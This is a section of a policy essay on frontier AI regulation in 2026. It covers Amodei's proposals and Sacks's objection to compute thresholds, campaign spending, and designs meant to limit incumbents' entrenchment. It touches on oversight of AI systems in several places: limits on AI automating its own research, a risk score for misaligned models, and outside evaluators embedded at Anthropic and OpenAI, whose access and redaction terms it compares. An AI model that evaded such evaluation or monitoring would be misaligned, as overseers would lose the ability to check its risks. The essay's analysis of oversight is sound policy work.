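### Amodei's November proposals and Sacks's reply

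At the end of November, Amodei turned the September essay into an outline for legislation, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). It has five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside the companies, speed limits to prevent AI from fully automating its own improvement, and control over the pace of frontier development. One proposal is a pause of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new model to help develop the next one. The government might also be able to block training or releases. Sacks called the plan regulatory capture, according to AIAIAI.FYI's summary of an Axios report, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits on frontier* (2026). Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) raised the same suspicion about the companies generally. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports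 a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

Sacks's most specific objection was again to the threshold. On 30 November he said that a cutoff of 10²⁵ FLOP was about one-hundredth of the compute used for leading models and would burden smaller developers, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). At the illustrative prices used earlier, a training run at that threshold costs about $14 million, and one at 10²⁷ FLOP costs $1.4 billion. A $2 million compliance bill would add 14% to the cost of the smaller run and 0.14% to that of the larger one.

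The threshold also determines who would lose from the pause. Suppose a new model makes a company's research 50% faster. During a 90-day wait, the company does 90 days of work at its old pace instead of the equivalent of 135, so it loses 45 days of progress. If the rule covers only the leaders, a rival three months behind could make up about half the gap. If the rule starts at 10²⁵ FLOP, that rival has to wait too, and the leader keeps much more of its advantage. The proposal could therefore reduce Anthropic's lead or help preserve it, depending on the threshold.

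Amodei replies that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, and that it has begun to follow the new principles voluntarily. Lawfare notes that he has also said repeatedly that rules should spare smaller companies that aren't at the frontier. One test would be to offer Anthropic a much higher compute threshold, or a revenue test like California's. If the company wants to restrain only frontier developers, it should have little reason to refuse. But a refusal wouldn't prove bad faith, because dangerous capabilities take less and less compute to develop, and a threshold of 10²⁷ FLOP would miss many of them.

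| Proposal | Costs the proposer more than rivals? | Reaches companies too small to pose the risk? | Weaker text in private? | Support from critics without a stake? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's licence, 2023 | Probably not, relative to revenue | Unknown, as he gave no threshold | Yes, on European rules the year before | Some, for an independent agency |
| Anthropic's draft bill | No, it would protect developers from blocking | Possibly, at 10²⁵ FLOP | Yes, the draft itself | Little, as safety advocates opposed it |
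| September slowdown | Yes, if followers are exempt | No, it was aimed at major companies | Partly, as the October draft left it out | Yes for slowing down, no for industry control |
| November proposals | Depends on the threshold | Possibly, at 10²⁵ FLOP | No evidence so far | For some elements |

Cimino said the October draft left out the slowdown because the ideas were too new to turn into legal text. That explanation became less convincing about seven weeks after the leak, when the SAFE AI Act's sponsors put limits on capability growth into a discussion draft. Their draft is also the best evidence that the idea appeals to people outside the industry.

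### Money for and against regulation

At the start of the 2026 election year, opponents of strict AI rules had far more campaign money than supporters. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it had raised $125 million in 2025. Meta planned to spend $65 million on state elections, *The New York Times* reported in February. Anthropic gave $20 million that month to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. The group hoped to raise $50 million to $75 million in total.

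| Organisation | Position | Amount | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Light national rules that override state laws | $125 million | Raised in 2025 |
| Meta's political funds | Against strict state rules | $65 million | Planned for 2026 |
| Public First Action | For AI safeguards | $50–75 million | Fundraising goal, including $20 million from Anthropic |

On these figures, the opponents' advantage was between 2.5 and 3.8 to one. The figures date from before the campaign, so actual spending by the November elections may have been quite different. Politicians have also received larger sums than either side's AI money for reasons that had little to do with AI. Birhane and colleagues put Musk's contributions to pro-Trump groups before the 2024 elections at $250 million. Such a donation can buy goodwill that is useful when officials later review the donor's models.

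Spending on lobbyists is harder to assign to a side, because companies must disclose the subjects they lobby on but not how much they spend on each or what they ask for. In 2025 Meta reported about $26 million of federal lobbying, and OpenAI and Anthropic reported about $3 million each. Meta's total covers children's safety and many other matters, while Anthropic's would cover requests both for stricter testing and for making models harder to block.

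Wei's experts fear that industry influence will produce weak regulation, and the campaign money fits that fear better than it fits the theory that the industry is united behind barriers to entry. The money also reveals a division inside OpenAI. Its leaders have said that companies should prove their safety measures before building more capable systems, while its president, Brockman, has helped finance a campaign against strict rules. He gave the money personally, so it isn't proof of what OpenAI wants, but a legislator who hears both messages may reasonably wonder which one the company would defend when negotiating a bill's text.

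## Designs meant to limit entrenchment

A misuse control harms competition less if it exempts developers that pose little danger, if officials apply it quickly and openly, or if newcomers get help obtaining what incumbents already have. Governments have tried few such designs on AI, so most of the evidence comes from other industries. Most of these designs give up some protection against misuse.

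### Covering companies by what they spend

Compliance costs are hardest on developers with little money, so the simplest remedy is to regulate only rich ones. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose that laws apply to large AI companies instead of particular models. Their sample text covers any company that spent more than $1 billion on developing general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. A legislature could choose another amount, count only spending on computing, or add a compute threshold. Ball later joined OpenAI, which such a law would cover.

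A covered company would have duties that no test of a model can replace, such as guarding secret training methods and checking new staff for saboteurs. It could report on any dangerous abilities it had found, both at regular intervals and before major decisions, so nobody would have to decide which updates count as new models. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare this with American regulation of banks and insurers, whose products change quickly. They leave open how strict the duties should be, with options ranging from public disclosure to something like the constant inspection of nuclear plants.

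Spending is also easier to define than training compute. A law that counts compute has to specify whether the total includes compute used for failed training runs, generating synthetic training data, and learning after release. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of o1-mini, a small 2024 OpenAI model that could beat many frontier models at mathematics and programming but almost certainly took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. A spending test would still cover OpenAI. Unlike California's revenue test, it would also cover a start-up that had spent billions but sold nothing.

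A company might try to avoid the test by dividing its research among several subsidiaries. American courts and regulators can already treat such subsidiaries as one business, for example in banking and labour law. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect evasion to be obvious because only five to ten American companies work at the frontier.

Neither California's nor New York's frontier AI law relies on research spending. However, the nonprofit METR has tried a voluntary assessment of whole companies. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, participants shared their most capable internal models and non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR designed the exercise to run periodically, whether or not a company was about to release anything.

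### Duties that grow by degrees

With a single $1 billion spending threshold, a company that spends $990 million has no duties, while one that spends $1.01 billion has all of them. Mehta's *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) proposes a more gradual system based on Basel III, the international banking rules that followed the 2008 financial crisis. Just as Basel III requires banks with riskier assets to hold more capital, Mehta's scheme would require developers with riskier systems to do more testing, undergo more independent audits and deploy more slowly.

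One of Mehta's measures estimates how much damage a misaligned model could do:

*score = C × A × R*

*C* is the compute used in training. *A* is the model's autonomy and *R* its reach, both on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is the highest level in the industry. Suppose an incumbent and a newcomer each train a model with 10²⁶ FLOP and an autonomy of 0.5. A compute threshold would treat the two models alike. But if the incumbent's model has the widest reach in the industry, it scores 5 × 10²⁵. If the newcomer's has 2% of that reach, it scores 10²⁴, one-fiftieth as much, and the newcomer has much lighter duties.

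Mehta designed the score for AI that companies use internally. It would work badly against deliberate misuse, because a terrorist needs only one copy of a model, whereas the damage from a malfunction grows with the number of people who depend on the model. Mehta partly allows for this by giving very capable models a minimum value for reach, and by tightening controls at once when a model fails a test for dangerous abilities. A score for misuse would have to give such tests much more weight. No regulator has tried the scheme on AI.

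### When a small developer has a dangerous model

A law that covers only developers who spend heavily will miss dangerous models if they become cheap to build. In the example used earlier for compute thresholds, the cost of training a model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen falls from $139 million to $5 million in three years. Even if staff and failed experiments bring the total to $20 million, the developer spends only 2% of the amount that would trigger Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample law, so it could publish the weights without telling anyone beforehand.

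Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer to this. They say a second set of rules could cover smaller companies with such models if there were only a few, but they doubt the number would stay small for long. Strict limits on using or possessing capable models would threaten personal liberty and might fail without international cooperation. They are more confident about protecting critical infrastructure, partly by using frontier models.

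A cheap, compulsory test could close part of the gap. Before publishing a model's weights, every developer above a low compute threshold, whatever its size, would have to run a standard test of whether the model helps with biological weapons. Developers would face further duties only if their model failed. At an assumed price of $50,000, the test would add 1% to the cost of a $5 million training run, while a $2 million compliance programme would add 40%. If 300 developers a year took the test, the total would be $15 million, which a government could easily pay.

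Ball and Ramakrishnan object to rules that depend on a model's dangerous abilities, because developers would then have a reason not to look for those abilities. A compulsory test mostly solves that problem, but not their other one, which is that nobody is sure how to measure some of the dangers. The test would also miss any danger it wasn't designed for, and the requirement wouldn't bind the Chinese developers that publish most of the best open models.

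### Deadlines, written reasons and court review

Some newcomers will still need approval, and the procedure determines how much of a burden that is. The regulator can start to reduce the burden by publishing its criteria, and it can still keep the exact test questions secret.

A deadline limits the cost of waiting, especially if the developer may go ahead when officials miss it. American drug law once worked this way. According to *Certified Safe*, a 1938 act gave the Food and Drug Administration 60 days to reject an unsafe drug, and Congress extended this to 180 days in 1962 after the thalidomide disaster. A start-up that spends $5 million a month would lose at most $10 million during a 60-day wait and $30 million during a 180-day wait.

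Automatic approval could let a harmful product through when an agency is overworked. Frances Kelsey, a federal drug reviewer, kept thalidomide off the American market by repeatedly finding the application incomplete, which restarted the 60-day clock. A law banning such restarts would have made the deadline more reliable for honest companies, but it might also have caused thousands of birth defects. Automatic approval makes more sense for closed AI models, which a developer can still withdraw, than for open weights. For open weights, the law could instead require officials who need more time to ask a court for it.

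Written reasons reduce the cost of a refusal. In the earlier licensing example, a company that spent $4 billion on a model with an 80% chance of approval needed to earn $5 billion from an approved model to break even on average, because a refused one was worthless. If officials explained the fault and the company could always fix it for $200 million and win approval, it would need to earn only $4.04 billion. The real saving would be smaller because some faults can't be fixed. Later applicants could also learn from the reasons what to avoid, though officials would have to leave out details that could help an attacker.

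Court review matters most when officials block a model that people already use. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to give the president a clear power to restrict models temporarily. The law would require disclosure, provide access to the courts and possibly let Congress overrule the decision. These safeguards would apply whichever legal power officials used, and would also protect open-weight models.

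A temporary order restricting a model could lapse after 14 days unless a court extended it. When the government restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, the models were unavailable for 19 days. Under this rule, officials would have had to show a judge their evidence to keep the restriction in place that long. However, a judge might misunderstand the evidence and let a dangerous model return. Few companies could use even a quick procedure without money for lawyers, so a small developer might need the government to pay its legal costs if it won.

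### Expiry dates and threshold reviews

A control can stay in force after the danger it was meant for has passed. An expiry date makes the control's supporters show that it is still useful, for instance by testing whether attackers can get the same help from a free model. If attackers can, limiting access to a new competitor's model protects nobody. But a useful control could lapse if it expired while a legislature was deadlocked, and incumbents that benefited from the control would have a strong reason to lobby for its renewal.

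Scheduled reviews are less drastic. Mehta would have regulators review reporting requirements for companies at least once a year, with a faster procedure for new kinds of risk. Regulators could review compute thresholds on the same schedule, but they would need permission to lower them as well as raise them, which FRONTIER's July text doesn't give. A year's notice before a lower threshold took effect would let small developers budget for compliance, but it would also leave a newly dangerous class of models uncovered in the meantime.

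Frequent reviews reopen the rules to political influence. Mehta points to the American rules for deciding which financial companies are important enough to need extra supervision. Regulators tightened those rules in 2023 and in 2026 proposed partly reversing the change. A start-up can plan for a strict rule more easily than for one that changes with each administration.

### Private regulators that compete

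A government agency may be slow, understaffed and unfamiliar with new kinds of model. In 2023, Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed an alternative called regulatory markets. According to Mehta, the government would set the results that AI developers must achieve, and licensed private regulators would compete to supervise them. The government would audit the private regulators. A start-up with an unusual model could choose a regulator that understood it instead of waiting for an agency.

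Private regulators may compete to be lenient. Before the 2008 crisis, companies paid credit-rating agencies to rate their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many securities that later failed. Charlie Bullock of LawAI expects the evaluators in Anthropic's draft bill to be lenient in the same way.

A private regulator has more reason to be lenient when it has few clients. Suppose it loses a client if it fails that client's model, and loses its licence, and therefore all its clients, if the government catches it passing a dangerous one. With eight equally valuable clients, failing a model costs it an eighth of its business, so leniency pays unless the chance of getting caught is above 12.5%. With only two clients, that threshold rises to 50%. Because there are so few frontier developers, private regulators would probably depend on one or two of them, which makes this design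 weakest for the most dangerous models.

An authority could remove much of the temptation by assigning each developer a regulator, collecting the fees itself and rechecking a random sample of decisions. A start-up would then lose the freedom to choose its regulator, which was the main attraction, but it could still get a quicker answer than from a single agency. The FRONTIER and MONITOR bills would both use independent verification organisations, but neither is law, so no one knows how such a market would work in AI.

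### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Both companies began placing outside evaluators in their organisations in late 2026. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that the company is also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in a company they assess.

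Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. The assessment discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was withholding information that "could accelerate other AI developers". That may be a good reason, since a careless competitor could use the same information. But such redactions also let an incumbent use a safety audit to reassure the public while protecting its lead, and readers can't check much of the evidence.

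METR was still free to state its main conclusions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. An evaluator that only wanted to please Anthropic would probably have left out the second finding.

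OpenAI followed on 16 November, and its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Sam Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September, but critics quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) called the result much narrower. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

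The terms differ between evaluators. Apollo described its terms in an announcement that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Transluce described its own in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Six people for four months, with selected models and records | Six weeks with a handful of models; OpenAI approves the staff and decides on further access |
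| What the company can remove | Any non-public information | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Non-public information, and all results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| What the evaluator can still reveal | Its main conclusions, and whether redactions mattered to them | How redactions affect its conclusions | Which access OpenAI refused, and whether the restrictions affected its conclusions |

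Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. OpenAI's general principles include time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). A short delay is sensible if a report would reveal a flaw that attackers could use. The ban on publishing results about internal models is harder to justify as a safeguard against concentrated power, because only OpenAI's own staff can use those models.

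None of these evaluators is fully independent of the companies. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI but relies on it for computing power and workspace. METR is funded by donations and has a conflict-of-interest policy, but AI companies have given it access to their models and free use of them. In its spring risk report, METR could disclose non-public information only if the participating companies had approved it. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions.

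A public authority could fix some of this by ruling on disputed redactions and receiving the full reports. Transluce's unredacted findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which is closer to the company than a regulator would be. A regulator could also give less credit for superficial audits. Mehta suggests weighting each hour of testing by the tester's access, with placeholder weights such as 1 for full access to the model's internals and 0.2 for ordinary use from outside.

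Embedding supervisors improves oversight of incumbents without burdening other developers, as long as only incumbents have to host them. If Congress required it of every developer, a start-up with 20 employees might have to host a team of six. Embedding does not by itself lower any barrier for newcomers.

### Public computing power and fair access

Newcomers also need chips, which exemptions don't provide. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* recommends public options, in which the government provides a service alongside private companies. A public computing centre could rent chips to start-ups and universities on equal terms, and they wouldn't have to show their plans to a rival. In January 2024, the US National Science Foundation began a pilot that gives researchers computing time, some of it donated by technology companies.

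Public compute would have to be enormous to create a challenger at the frontier. At $2 per chip-hour, $100 million a year pays for about 5,700 chips, which could perform 7.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in that year, less than one training run at California's threshold. Renting as many chips as Anthropic was using at the end of 2025 would cost about $21 billion a year. A smaller programme could still support competition just behind the frontier and let independent researchers test the leaders' safety claims. Attackers might apply for access, so the programme would have to vet large users. Officials would decide who got the chips, which could leave start-ups dependent on the government instead of on Google or Amazon.

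Fair access to restricted models costs much less. A rule could require developers to open a restricted model to every organisation that meets published security standards, say 90 days after the first partners get access. Small users could use the same independent credential described earlier for security researchers. If vetting costs $5,000 per organisation, a $10 million public fund could pay to vet 2,000 small companies and research groups.

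More users mean more chances of misuse. If each user has a 0.1% chance per year of stealing a capability or losing its password to someone who steals one, the chance of at least one incident a year is 18% with 200 users and 86% with 2,000. The developer can notice suspicious requests and close the account, so an incident would usually do less harm than the theft of a model's weights. For abilities that could start a pandemic, even one incident might be too many, and a short list of users would be easier to justify.

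Shared compliance tools lower costs without giving anyone new access. If 20 small developers each spend $2 million designing safety tests, they spend $40 million. If they instead share one public set of tests that cost $2 million to design, and each spend $100,000 to run it, the total is $4 million. The AI Evaluator Forum already publishes a standard for the conditions under which evaluators work, and Transluce plans to report against it. However, developers who rely on the same tests will all miss the dangers those tests don't detect. A regulator could accept the public tests alone from small developers and require the largest ones to design additional tests.

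### Competition conditions

Ordinary antitrust cases can take years, and each deals with one company's conduct. The law-review article therefore prefers rules that apply in advance, of the kind long used for networks and utilities. Several would suit the companies at the centre of misuse controls:

- Non-discrimination would require a cloud company to offer similar customers similar terms, so it could refuse a developer on published security grounds but not for competing with its own model.
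- Structural separation would stop a company from owning both a cloud business and a frontier developer.
- Interoperability would let customers move their applications and data to another supplier without rebuilding them.

Separation would remove the conflict of interest in customer checks, but it would also cut developers such as Anthropic off from some of their largest investors. Non-discrimination is less disruptive, though a regulator would have to tell honest caution from sabotage. Interoperability could also help banned users move to less careful suppliers, unless suppliers shared warnings about serious cases.

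A government could attach such conditions to a licence or to its own contracts. For example, it could refuse to buy from a developer that had signed exclusive deals for chips. Conditions on licences have a drawback also seen with the Civil Aeronautics Board. An authority that considers the state of the market as well as safety has more grounds for keeping a company out. The law could avoid this by fixing the conditions in advance and having a separate competition authority enforce them. A safe newcomer would then get its licence regardless of how many competitors it had.

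*An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* doubts that open models alone can limit entrenchment. Their makers and users still need chips and cloud services from a few suppliers, and large technology companies have used open software before to strengthen their own position. Open models can still provide some competition, but leaving them unregulated would do little about concentration in chips.

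### Limits on secret and exclusive government use

A government that reviews a model before anyone else can use it may be tempted to keep it to itself. Court review of blocked releases wouldn't prevent that, because a company with a large government contract might be happy to cooperate rather than challenge the block. The June executive order sets no limit on how long selected partners can have a model to themselves, and the framework that followed is secret.

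A law could set a maximum period for exclusive use, such as 60 days, and require officials to tell a bipartisan committee which agencies and companies have the model. It could ban officials from making approval depend on a model's political content. It could also entitle courts, legislators and opposition parties to use the same models as the president's staff, at the same time, so that those who restrain the president have equally good tools. These measures address power concentration directly and would help even if only three developers remained.

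Disclosure requirements create a security risk. Publishing a list of the partners with access to a model would show attackers which hospitals and power companies hadn't yet used it to find their own flaws. Reporting the list in confidence to a legislative committee avoids most of that risk, but depends on legislators being willing to object. An exception for military use would also be hard to avoid, and officials could stretch it. Governments have long briefed legislators in secret on intelligence matters, but the United States has no law requiring similar briefings on frontier models.

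### Reducing harm without restricting developers

Some measures protect people from misuse without affecting who can develop AI. For example, companies that make synthetic DNA can compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and check who is buying. An attacker may get instructions from any model, open or closed, but still has to obtain the DNA. These checks therefore keep working after a model's weights become public, unlike rules that restrict release.

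Screening has gaps. An attacker can look for a seller that doesn't screen, divide an order among several companies, or ask an AI model for a sequence that works like a known toxin without resembling it. Screening also shifts the fixed costs to DNA companies, and a small one may struggle to pay for software and experts, just as a small AI developer would. Governments could reduce that problem by providing free screening software.

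For cyberattacks, the equivalent measure is repairing software faster. In the earlier example, a model found 100 flaws a week while engineers fixed 30, which left 910 unrepaired after 13 weeks. If a government paid for enough engineers to fix 90 a week, only 130 would remain. Attackers can study a repair to find the original flaw, as GLM-5.3 did with Firefox, so users have to install repairs quickly for the money to be well spent.

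Measures such as DNA screening and equipment updates should usually come first, since they reduce harm without the loss of competition that the other designs are meant to repair. They can't fully replace controls on models. DNA screening does nothing against a natural pathogen that someone already has in a laboratory, many hospitals can't update old equipment, and some future dangers may have no comparable defense.

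### Matching each control with a fix

The best available fix depends on which barrier a control creates.

| Control | Main barrier to smaller developers | Best available fix | Remaining cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing | Delay and the risk of refusal | Cover only big spenders, with published criteria, deadlines, written reasons and quick court review | Officials may miss a dangerous model, or a small developer may build one without a licence |
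| Compute thresholds | Full duties reach small developers if legislators lower the threshold | Full duties for big spenders, and one cheap standard test for others that publish weights | The test misses unfamiliar dangers and doesn't bind foreign developers |
| Know-your-customer rules and trusted access | Cloud companies vet their own rivals, and large customers get the best models first | Public decisions on refusals, equal terms, shared credentials and an end date for exclusive access | More users to watch, and records that a government could misuse |
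| Open-weight restrictions | Start-ups lose cheap models to build on, and small developers may be unable to publish their own | Block only models that add serious risk, and remove dangerous material from training data | Nobody can recall a model that passed by mistake |
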